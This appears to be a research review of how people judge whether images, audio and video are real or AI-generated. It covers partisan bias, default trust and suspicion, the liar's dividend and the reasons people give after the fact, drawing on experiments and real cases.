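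As fabricated voices and faces improve, watching a video gives people less evidence beyond what they would get from reading its transcript. When Groh and colleagues replaced the voice actors with software trained on the presidents' voices, accuracy fell to 74% with full video but hardly changed with transcripts (58%). Their tools date from 2023 and earlier, so newer ones may narrow the gap further.

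People also rarely suspect a forgery from words alone. In another of the experiments, 200 participants said what came to mind. They voiced suspicion about 7.3% of fabricated transcripts and 4.8% of genuine ones, compared with 32.4% of deepfake videos and 6% of genuine videos.

A convincing picture can in turn make viewers less critical of what they hear. Groh and colleagues gave 206 people genuine speeches with either the politician's own voice or an actor's, some as video and some as sound alone. Accuracy was about 80% in both formats, but participants answered "actor" 55% of the time with sound alone and 45% with video. The footage made them more inclined to judge the voice real without making them better at recognising it.

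### Pictures that suit one side

Supporters and opponents of a politician usually disagree about what the politician would say or do, so one side can find a video plausible that the other finds absurd. In the survey by Barari, Lucas and Munger, 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats believed that the clip of Obama and Medvedev was real. A genuine clip showed Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans but only 58% of Democrats believed it was real.

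Partisan gaps were larger for genuine videos than for deepfakes. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) also found that people often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when they showed a leading politician from their own party in a scandal. The gap may have been smaller for deepfakes partly because the most outlandish ones seemed absurd to everybody.

In the first part of the survey, many of the same respondents had encountered a made-up scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic candidate for president. It deceived 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% of those who heard it as audio and 42% of those who read it as text. The video was no more deceptive than the text, which suggests that people judged the story more by what they already thought than by the footage.

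*Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* found a similar pattern with still images. Its 1,800 participants judged forty political pictures from social media, half AI-generated and half authentic, with half favourable to each US party. They correctly identified 81.8% of the AI-generated pictures and 64.1% of the authentic ones. They often classified authentic pictures as AI-generated when the pictures conflicted with their political views. Participants could tell the two kinds apart fairly well overall (d′ = 1.27), so political fit can matter even when there is a fair amount of visual evidence.

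In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 people rated how believable they found statements in deepfake videos of Biden. Republicans gave higher ratings than Democrats and independents, who did not differ from each other. Party accounted for 6.1% of the variation in ratings, and position on a seven-step scale from liberal to conservative accounted for 22.8%. Participants may have taken "believable" to mean either that Biden really made the statement or that the statement was true.

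Hameleers and colleagues, by contrast, found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans in classifying the Pelosi videos. But their estimate, a difference in odds of about 2.8 times, is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 14. The experiment could easily have missed gaps as large as those for the Obama and Trump clips, where Republicans' odds of believing the clip were four and three times those of Democrats, respectively.

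People who reject a fake because they oppose its politics can also seem skilled at spotting fakes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of social media comments in Sudan, concludes that people who resisted deepfakes often did so because they disagreed with the political message, not because they could detect AI. If so, the same people would be easier to deceive with a fake that matched their views. The evidence is observational, and people who comment on political posts are probably more partisan than those who just read them.

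### Motivated reasoning and its rivals

One explanation for these gaps is motivated reasoning, where people's wish for a particular conclusion distorts how they handle evidence. A Democrat who does not want Obama to have hinted at a deal with Russia would judge the footage more harshly for that reason. A second explanation is that people who fall for fakes mostly fail to think about them. A third is that people may reason soundly from different priors, since supporters of different parties follow different news, know different people and trust different sources.

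Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, expresses the difference between the motivated and the sound reasoner by adding a term to Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × motive

The odds are the odds that the item is true. The motive is how much more the person would like the item to be true than false, and φ is how strongly such wishes affect the person's judgment. When φ is zero, the equation is ordinary Bayes' rule written in logarithms, which turn its multiplication into addition.

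Without the motive term, the same evidence moves everyone's odds by the same factor. The viewers who began at 20% and 80% were 16 times apart in odds, and they stay 16 times apart however strong the evidence is. A gap in belief between Democrats and Republicans after watching a clip therefore does not show how either group treated the footage. If Republicans had already thought such a remark by Obama more likely, they could have weighed the video exactly as Democrats did and still believed it more often.

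Most experiments don't separate wanting a conclusion to be true from finding it plausible. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise designs in which researchers give people the same evidence but vary which side it favours or which party endorses it. The researchers mean to vary only whether people like the conclusion, but they also change how well it fits what people already believe. The experiments with political pictures have this problem because people usually also find pictures that flatter their party plausible.

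Ditto et al. (2019), defending a meta-analysis of partisan bias, reply that they chose the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation and that most scientists and laypeople regard the results as showing bias. The choice of studies is the better argument. Majority opinion can't settle the matter, because people may call a judgement biased simply because it starts from a prior they don't share.

Similar effects can appear where the motive is weak or absent. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), 182 participants, recruited mainly through German-language social media, watched genuine footage of a little-known US state politician whose speech was slurred. They then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the video 0.94 points higher on a seven-point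 scale of technical manipulation than those who read the apology. Few participants can have cared which party in Texas or Connecticut came out well, so they probably treated the claim as information about the video. However, every participant read one of the two statements, and an apology confirms that a video is real, so part of the difference may come from the apology.

*Beauty Is Human* gives an example outside politics where wishful thinking is hard to tell apart from sound inference. Among respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 88% believed their favourite picture was human-made, compared with 64% of those with the highest opinion. Even for the same AI-made picture, the critics were 8.9 percentage points more likely to believe a person had made it. They may not have wanted to admit liking a machine's work. But if they had disliked most of the AI art they had seen, liking a picture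 was a good reason to think a person had made it. The paper does not claim to separate these causes, partly because respondents gave their opinions of AI art after the test.

Some evidence supports the view that people simply fail to think. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after new information with the beliefs Bayes' rule would have given them, and measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Higher scorers ended closer to the Bayesian result, and there was little evidence that they used their ability to defend their own side. In the speech experiments by Groh and colleagues, accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher for each of the test's three questions a participant answered correctly.

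Lack of thought can explain why people make mistakes, but it can explain why the mistakes favour their own side only together with prior beliefs or wishes. A viewer who gives a video no thought may judge it by what seemed likely beforehand, so lack of thought and prior beliefs are easy to combine as explanations.

People's own accounts are of limited use in showing how prior beliefs affect their judgements. Hameleers and colleagues classified 36.2% of responses to the deepfakes as attempts to be accurate, and only 4.1% as rejections based on dislike of Pelosi. But few people would write that they rejected a video because its message was unwelcome, or even know that they had. One participant, quoted as an example of an accuracy judgement, gave both kinds of reason, saying that Pelosi would never say such a thing and that she was "all about money".

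### Experiments that could tell them apart

Thaler's own experiment comes closest to a clean test, although it used text. He asked about 1,000 Americans questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime, immigration and gun laws. For each question, participants gave the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their number. The source of the message either always told the truth or always lied, and participants judged which kind of source it was.

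A participant reasoning by Bayes' rule would learn nothing about the source from the message. The participant had judged "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, so both messages are equally likely to come from the truthful source. Any preference for one of them must come from something other than the prior.

Participants thought messages favourable to their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than unfavourable ones. The difference was clear for eight of the nine political topics and larger for stronger partisans. Messages on neutral topics fell in between, and a repeat of the experiment a year later gave the same result.

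If the two averages lay evenly on either side of 50%, the 9 points would mean that a wish multiplied or divided the odds by about 1.2, roughly the same effect as the weak visual evidence in the example above. Motivated reasoning of that size would matter little for an obvious fake, but for a picture that looks as likely to be real as fake, it could influence the viewer as much as anything they see.

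Researchers could adapt the design to pictures. They might ask each participant for a number that they think attendance at a politician's rally was equally likely to be above or below. Participants would then see a picture of a crowd visibly larger or smaller than their number. They would be told beforehand that real photographs fall on the same side of the number as the true attendance, and AI-generated ones on the opposite side. Given their own estimates, a larger crowd would be no more likely to be real than a smaller one. If supporters still accepted the large crowd as real and opponents the small one, their priors about the rally could not be the reason. The pictures would have to look equally realistic at both sizes, and researchers could check this with people who had no opinion of the politician.

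Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that experiments should change people's motives, and says that none has yet done so cleanly. Researchers could promise some randomly chosen participants a bonus if a picture turns out to be genuine, whatever they answer, while also paying everyone for correct answers. The bonus would give people a reason to hope the picture was real without giving them evidence that it was. A small payment may not motivate people the way political loyalty does, so finding no effect would be less informative than finding one.

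A simpler improvement would be to ask participants how likely the event is before they see the picture. Researchers could then check whether the two sides' odds move by the same factor. An equal shift would be strong evidence that the gap between the parties existed before anyone saw the picture. An unequal shift would not prove motivated reasoning, because people may have good reasons to weigh the same footage differently. For example, someone who has watched hundreds of Trump's speeches can learn more from a clip of his voice than someone who has watched three.

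### Familiar pictures

Repetition can also make something seem true. Psychologists have shown many times that people rate statements they have met before as more accurate than new ones. Much less research has tested whether a repeated image or video seems more authentic, and the best-known results concern related questions. Experiments cited by Groh and colleagues found that photographs can lead people to believe a false claim even when the photographs offer no evidence for it. The finding by Miller and colleagues about familiar-looking faces is not evidence about repetition, because participants had not seen those faces before.

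Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could win back support by falsely calling a scandal misinformation, even among the opposing party's supporters. According to Brookings, this worked when people read about the scandal, but mostly not when they saw it on video. Grohmann and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the video result, because half of those videos were somewhat familiar to the participants, who may therefore have believed them more firmly. They chose obscure politicians for that reason, and found that the false claim did work.

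The two sets of experiments also differed in that Schiff and colleagues compared the claim with no response, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to show the clip to randomly chosen participants days earlier, then ask all participants whether it was real.

Pictures can also change what people remember, and so what will seem familiar or plausible later. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment in which doctored photographs gave people false memories of a childhood balloon ride, and another in which they changed how people remembered the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest. Neither experiment compared the pictures with a written account, which Ching and colleagues consider a common weakness in this research. Researchers who made that comparison found that photographs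 produced no more false memories than written stories, and that deepfake videos produced no more than the same false news in text.

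## Default trust and default suspicion

Viewers who believe fakes are common approach every item in a feed differently from those who believe fakes are rare. Deception researchers studied such prior beliefs long before AI could generate a convincing photograph.

### Believing until something triggers doubt

Truth bias is the tendency to believe what other people say, whether or not it is true. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains it with truth-default theory. He argues that people are honest unless they have a reason not to be, and that others believe them unless something triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, people don't consider that someone might be lying.

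Trusting by default saves effort and is usually right, because most messages are honest. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that nobody could assess every piece of incoming information. The drawback is that the rare liar goes unchallenged. Levine (2022) uses his theory to explain why people are much easier to deceive in some situations than in others. For political falsehoods, he expects acceptance to depend on whether the message fits the person's beliefs, on social congruence and on repetition.

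The psychologist Chris Street explains truth bias differently, as an informed guess. The signs of lying are weak, so people fall back on context, which usually suggests the speaker is honest. If he is right, people lean towards belief partly because experimenters make them choose. Street and Kingstone tested this by letting people say they were unsure, and the bias disappeared.

In Levine's account, someone who scrolls past a fake picture may never have considered where it came from, so a single trigger can change their response completely. In Street's account, people instead guess from what they know about their feeds, so they should become gradually more doubtful as fakes become more common. Few experiments on images offer an "unsure" option, which makes the two accounts hard to tell apart.

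Believing a person is also different from believing a picture, because someone can honestly share an AI-generated landscape that they think is a photograph. Xue and colleagues acknowledge the difference but suggest that viewers start from a similar assumption, that footage records something that happened.

### A general default and a belief about one event

Bayes' rule separates a belief about how common fakes are from a belief about one event:

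prior odds that this item is fake = odds that any item in the feed is fake × (frequency of such content among fakes ÷ its frequency among real items)

Suppose 10% of the clips in a feed are AI-generated, so the odds that any given clip is fake are 1 to 9. If cat videos are equally common among fake and real clips, a cat video has a 10% chance of being fake before anyone looks closely. If clips of a president resigning are 200 times as common among fakes as among real clips, such a clip has a 96% chance of being fake.

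A warning that AI videos are everywhere raises the first factor, which makes people more suspicious of both clips. A news report that the president has resigned lowers the second factor for the resignation clip but doesn't affect the cat clip. In signal-detection terms, a change in the default moves the criterion for every item, while a belief about an event moves it only for the item showing that event.

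### How far the default moves

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), one group of people judged images of everyday life and another judged images of special scenarios. When asked at the end which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the special-scenarios group chose "AI-generated". The researchers call this a crisis of trust.

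Both groups of participants, however, flagged only about 20% of the real images and had a positive criterion, meaning that they tended to answer "real". They may have been undecided about only a few images, or they may have reported caution that they felt but rarely acted on. Polls that ask people how suspicious they are could overstate suspicion for the same reason.

The table sets these results beside experiments described earlier. The criterion comes from each study's group percentages.

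| Study | AI-generated items flagged | Real items flagged | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, videos of speeches, viewers said what came to mind | 32.4% | 6% | 1.01 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, special scenarios | 39.6% | 20.6% | 0.54 |
| Cooke and colleagues, items laid out like a feed | 38.8% | 35.4% | 0.33 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday life | 58.3% | 20.0% | 0.32 |
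| Xue and colleagues, silent videos | 61.5% | 36.5% | 0.02 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | −0.02 |
| *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, political pictures | 81.8% | 35.9% | −0.27 |

People's default attitude to images and videos ranges from strong trust to mild suspicion across studies, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why.

A higher criterion also doesn't always mean more trust. The two groups in *Bridging the Gap* doubted real images equally often, and the criterion was higher for the special scenarios only because those participants caught fewer fakes. As generators improve, viewers will seem to lean more towards "real" even if they doubt real photographs as often as before.

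### Why the question itself raises suspicion

If Levine is right, the question "real or AI-generated?" is a trigger. It prompts participants to consider that an image or video could be fake, which they might never have done while scrolling, so the experiment measures how they judge after that prompt.

Only the first row of the table covers viewers who weren't asked about authenticity, and its criterion, 1.01, is by far the highest. When Groh and colleagues asked participants to judge authenticity, they got about 82% right with full video, while the unprompted viewers voiced doubts about fewer than a third of the deepfakes. Some of the unprompted viewers may have had doubts they didn't mention, so 1.01 probably overstates their trust, but the gap is large.

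Experimenters can also suggest how much suspicion is appropriate. Makowski and colleagues told participants that half the faces in their study were fake, although all of them were real. PsyPost notes that this may have led participants to call more faces AI-generated.

Even without such a statement, people in a test may reasonably guess that about half the items are fake, and they are usually right. The best criterion is then zero, close to what Xue and colleagues found. In a feed where 10% of videos are AI-generated, the formula in the previous section gives a best criterion of 3.3 for a viewer with the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.66), so that viewer should call almost everything real. A neutral criterion in the laboratory therefore doesn't show that people would be neutral at home, or that they should be.

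*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* notes that people pay more attention in the lab than when scrolling. Experiments therefore probably overstate both how suspicious people are and how well they can tell real from fake.

### Impostor bias

*GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term impostor bias for an excessive default scepticism about images, audio and video that comes from knowing what AI can do. To measure this bias, Casu and colleagues asked 746 people to tell real images from AI-generated ones in five versions of a test, reported in *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality* (2025). Average accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5% across the versions, which is close to guessing.

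Casu and colleagues report that participants consistently doubted AI-generated images more than real ones, and take this as evidence of impostor bias. The evidence is weak, because viewers who can partly tell the two apart would do the same. Impostor bias would show up as doubt about real photographs, and as more doubt among people who have just learned what AI can do than among people who haven't. Accuracy near 50% isn't evidence of it either, because accuracy alone doesn't show whether people favour answering "real" or "AI-generated".

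The same study found that participants often changed their answers after an algorithm suggested one, an effect called automation bias. IPLAB's *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, a summary by the researchers' laboratory, adds that they did so even when the suggestion was wrong. People who doubt everything and can't tell real images from fake ones may have little choice but to rely on someone else's judgment. Men changed their answers more than women in all five versions. In one version, accuracy fell by about 1.7% with each image, which Casu and colleagues attribute to tiredness.

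### Whether warnings sharpen judgement

Experiments on lying suggest that a general warning about deepfakes may make people say "fake" more often without making them better at telling real from fake. Participants put on their guard catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, so their overall accuracy stays about the same.

In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that telling participants about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated political videos, but made them more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. Grohmann and colleagues cite other research in which awareness of misinformation made accurate information seem less credible.

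Practice with examples works better than a warning alone. In *Bridging the Gap*, participants recognised 42.1% of AI-generated images before seeing a few examples and 55.9% afterwards. Accuracy on real images also rose, from 77.5% to 81.9%, so participants did not become more likely to reject real photographs. Sensitivity nearly doubled, from a d′ of 0.56 to 1.06.

One-sided training examples can still teach suspicion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session with 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which could have led analysts to believe that most images are fake. The researchers chose real images that had flaws, such as compression damage and inconsistent focus, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is AI-generated. They also calculated sensitivity and criterion separately, to check that the improvement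 was more than a greater readiness to answer "AI".

People who doubt a picture's origin can also come to doubt the claim it illustrates. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), labeling images as AI-generated made participants less likely to believe the true claims they accompanied. The researchers suspect a general aversion to AI is the cause. Participants may also have had a sensible reason, since real news stories don't usually need an AI-generated picture.

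### The cost of suspicion when fakes are rare

Viewers A and B from the first section were equally accurate when half the items were AI-generated. A flags 70% of AI-generated items and 40% of real ones, while B flags 40% and 10%. When fewer than half the items are AI-generated, B is more accurate, and B's lead grows as they become rarer.

| Share of feed that is AI-generated | A's accuracy | Share of A's flags that are AI | B's accuracy | Share of B's flags that are AI | Accuracy of always answering "real" |
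|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 64% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 43% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 16% | 85% | 31% | 90% |

When 10% of items are fake, both viewers flag more real items than fake ones. Both are also less accurate overall than someone who never suspects anything, though that person never catches a fake. The average participant in the experiment by Xue and colleagues would do about as badly as A, with 16% of flags correct.

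A and B differ in sensitivity as well as caution, so the effect of a warning is easier to see by changing only B's criterion. If a warning moved B to a neutral criterion without changing B's sensitivity, B would flag 70% of AI-generated items and 30% of real ones. In the same feed, B would catch 3 more fakes but reject 18 more genuine items, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 70%. The warning would be worthwhile only if a missed fake did at least six times as much harm as a rejected genuine item. That might be true of fraudulent payment requests, but with footage of a massacre, rejecting a genuine video may do more harm than believing a fake.

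The result depends on how common fakes are, and nobody knows the figure for a typical feed. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the forensics researcher Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If that is right and "fake" there means AI-generated, the top row of the table applies and warning B does not reduce accuracy. The share surely varies between a family chat and a feed of viral clips, so a single default is unlikely to suit both.

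### The liar's dividend

When people know that footage can be faked, someone caught on camera can claim that the real footage is fake. In 2019, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit to the liar the "liar's dividend". The liar benefits only if viewers find the claim believable, but no deepfake has to exist.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw the politician claim that the story was misinformation and either stress that nobody can know what is true any more or blame political opponents. Participants then said whether they would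 support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Both claims worked against written reports. Pooled across the experiments, they raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of participants who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Supporters of the opposing party also became more supportive of the politician, so loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

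The claims mostly failed against video. Schiff and colleagues tested each claim twice against footage, and only one of the four tests showed a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents in November 2022. If the claims had no effect, at least one of four tests would still show a significant gain about one time in ten. The researchers also suggest that the gain may be real, because the experiment took place just after an election, when party feeling was high, and only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. The text and video tests aren't quite comparable, because the politicians denied the written story but had to claim that somebody had faked the video.

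The reason the claims worked against text is less clear. In the last experiment, 44% of people who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments, which used vaguer questions, found no reliable change in belief, although support rose in those too. The claims also had no effect on trust in the media. In the remaining experiment, claiming misinformation earned more support than an apology (0.10 standard deviations), but not significantly more than a plain denial. Some of the dividend may therefore come from denial in general rather than from claims of misinformation in particular.

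Grohmann and colleagues found a much larger effect for video in their experiment with slurred speeches. Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology. But apologising meant admitting to being drunk at work, and that admission may explain most of the difference. The researchers attributed only 0.20 of the 1.22 points to doubts about the video.

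They also apply truth-default theory to the politician's statement. Viewers who believe people by default will tend to believe a denial too. The default that normally leads them to accept genuine footage can then lead them to doubt it.

Viewers don't always believe someone who claims that a recording of them is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes how Ardol, a Sudanese public figure, dismissed a recording as AI-generated and argued that samples of his voice were easy to obtain. Most commenters rejected this because they thought AI could not yet produce the recording's insider jokes and local jargon. That argument will weaken as AI gets better at both. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments before video generators became widely available, so their reassuring result for video may no longer hold.

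On 1 September 2025, an Instagram account posted a video of somebody throwing a black bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'* (Bennett, 2025) reports that a White House official said the next day that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Hours later, President Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" and that the windows don't open. Farid found no AI watermark in the video, and its shadows and waving flags looked physically consistent, according to Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window*. *Trump says the video of garbage bags* (Smith, 2025) reports that Trump also said people "blame AI" to cover up bad things.

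The case shows how easy the claim is to make, but not that it helped Trump. He may have believed what he said, and nobody measured whether viewers did. His own staff's statement also made the claim unusually easy to check.

Missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, killing at least 121 children and 26 teachers. Democracy Now! reports that Trump suggested images of the destruction were AI-generated. The Online Citizen's *US Tomahawk missile linked to Iran school strike* (2026) reports that Farid and Siwei Lyu examined a video for the Washington Post that showed a missile hitting the area, and found no sign of manipulation. Trump may not have been referring to that video.

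In court, claiming that a recording is fake can help a defendant even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on cases before the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who says that somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. If the judges take the possibility seriously, the prosecution may have to spend time and call experts to show that the recording is genuine.

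## Reasons given after the judgement

People who call a picture AI-generated can usually give a reason, such as a thumb that bends the wrong way or shadows that don't match. Researchers can rely on these reasons only if the features people name are the ones that led to the judgement.

In retrospective rationalisation, the reasons a viewer gives did not lead to the judgement, because the viewer put them together afterwards. For example, a woman might glance at a picture of a street market, decide that AI generated it, and a few seconds later tell a friend that the writing on one sign is garbled. She may be rationalising, but her remark could have other explanations.

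She could be lying. Perhaps she read in the comments that the picture was fake and wants to seem observant. If so, she knows the sign had nothing to do with her verdict, whereas people who rationalise believe the reasons they give.

She could be describing something she really perceived. The sign may have looked wrong to her at first glance and led to her verdict, and she then needed a few seconds to work out what had bothered her.

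She may also have decided for some other reason, then looked again and noticed the sign for the first time. The sign gives her a good reason to keep her verdict, and she is rationalising only if she believes it was her original reason.

Suppose a woman tells a friend that a picture is fake because the writing on a sign in it is garbled. In a clear case of rationalisation, something else swayed her, such as a belief that most pictures like this are fake, and she mentions the sign because people usually point to garbled writing. Her friend would hear the same explanation whether or not the sign had swayed her, and the sign may well be garbled either way.

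### The classic experiments

To show that somebody's stated reason is wrong, researchers need to know the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, set up situations in which they knew it. In one, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Almost four times as many people chose the rightmost pair as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

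In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as which detergent came to mind. Learning related pairs, such as "ocean-moon" for Tide, raised the share who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

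An experiment with a filmed interview is the closest parallel to judging pictures. Students watched a teacher with a European accent act either friendly or cold. Those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms more irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They then said these features had made them dislike him, which reversed cause and effect. Someone who already distrusts a picture might similarly find its lighting odd, then name the lighting as the reason for the distrust.

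Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a decision work out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than remembering how they made it. If so, outsiders should be able to guess the reasons just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application, varying five details such as the applicant's looks and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

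The participants' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99). Both groups were almost exactly right about ratings of intelligence, where everybody knows that good academic results count. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' reports had little or no relation to the actual effects (correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11). A stated reason can therefore be correct even if the person didn't find it by introspection. Someone who says that a malformed hand gave a picture away may be right because malformed hands often do give pictures away.

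The evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about the effects were often wrong. They acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. Each correlation in the job experiment compares group averages for only five details, so it is weak evidence of what any one participant knew. Critics reanalysed that experiment with different statistical tests and concluded that participants had some access to their own reasons.

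Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) argue in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that this line of research stalled because nobody could say what a genuine report of one's reasons should look like. So they collected reasons they knew to be false and compared them with ordinary ones.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

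Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who mentioned a swap afterwards. The researchers call this choice blindness. Some participants praised features that only the swapped face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which reasons were for swapped faces found those reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. A computer analysis of the wording in the 2006 study, which had 80 new participants, also found very few differences between the two sets of reasons.

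These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, and that neither they nor a listener can tell from the explanation that the choice wasn't theirs. They don't show how often ordinary explanations are made up. The effect is also easier to produce with judgements of taste, because someone who slightly prefers one face can still see what is attractive about the other.

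Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied a judgement closer to a factual one. Fifty people repeatedly chose the better of two AI-written answers and then justified each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants reported only 9% of these 200 swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as "specific and accurate" despite its errors. The page showed only one answer, which made swaps harder to notice. Some participants who hadn't reported a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it.

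Accepting a swapped choice can also change what people remember. In an experiment by Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom with faces and abstract patterns, people often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. If judgements about authenticity work the same way, viewers could invent a reason for one picture and then apply it as a rule to the next.

### Haidt's model of moral judgement

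In *The emotional dog and its rational tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argues that moral judgements usually come from intuitions, which are quick, automatic evaluations. People then construct arguments for the verdict they have already reached. In his model, people reason mainly to influence one another and seldom to change their own minds in private. Haidt describes people who struggle to explain a moral verdict as "morally dumbfounded".

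The same sequence could occur with pictures: a viewer forms an impression at a glance, then looks for a flaw to show other people. But Haidt's theory is about moral judgement, and judgements about pictures may differ because whether a camera recorded a scene is a matter of fact, which evidence in the picture can sometimes settle. Somebody who searches an image and finds a merged hand can change their mind without anyone else's influence.

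A quick verdict can also depend on earlier reasoning. Someone who once worked out that image generators were bad at lettering may later judge an image fake as soon as they see a garbled sign, and will be right to give the sign as their reason.

### When people can report their reasons

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they were paying attention to, because it was in short-term memory. Reports go wrong when an experimenter asks about something people never attended to, since they then have to infer an answer. The stocking experiment fits this account if shoppers were attending to the fabric and not to where the stockings lay on the table.

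Ericsson and Simon recommend different methods from those that produced the famous failures of self-report. People who think aloud during a task report what they are attending to at that moment, whereas people questioned afterwards rely on memory, which fades. Questions about a whole series of items also invite them to generalise. Someone who merely agrees that they used a certain strategy may be guessing, but it is much harder to give a specific, relevant detail without having noticed it.

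Both pairs of authors hold that people fill in missing reasons by inference, and they disagree mainly about how often people have to. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, nevertheless presents them as typical of polarised positions on introspection.

Ericsson and Simon's account implies that viewers who deliberately check the hands in a picture should be able to report this reliably. Those who decide in a second should remember fewer details and invent more of their explanation, so rationalisation should be most common after the quickest judgements.

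Their account also gives researchers a reason to be careful about how they collect explanations, because asking people to report things they wouldn't otherwise attend to can change how they think. A viewer who must justify the answer "AI-generated" may start searching for flaws and reach a verdict they wouldn't have reached while scrolling.

Most picture experiments fall short of these recommendations. Participants in the experiments with Firefly faces and recent portraits reported which features they had relied on in general, not what they had noticed in each picture. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, analysts who believed an image was AI-generated could explain why in a text box directly below it, so they could look for a reason while typing. The box was only for those images, so the study collected no reasons for trusting a picture.

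*Human vs. AI* (2024) laid a three-by-three grid over each image and asked 200 participants to mark the squares that had influenced their decision. This helps people who can see that something is wrong but can't put it into words. The marks are still self-reports, and participants can mark a square because it seems like a likely place for a flaw.

### Reasons in a Reddit community

The forum r/RealOrAI is an unusually large source of reasons that people gave outside a laboratory. Its rules require anyone who says an item is AI-generated to explain why. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*, Tuğrulcan Elmas analysed the forum's activity from May 2025, when a moderation bot began collecting answers, to April 2026.

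Some people post items because they want help. Others already know the answer and post a challenge, which they must label as a guess. They send the answer privately to the bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a score for how strongly commenters leaned towards "AI". Elmas could compare the community's judgements with the posters' answers for 285 such challenges, 119 AI-generated and 166 real.

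The community judged 72.3% of the items correctly. It wrongly flagged 55 real items as AI-generated and missed 24 AI-generated ones, but there were also more real items to get wrong. It flagged 80% of the AI-generated items and 33% of the real ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a criterion of about −0.20, a mild leaning towards "AI-generated".

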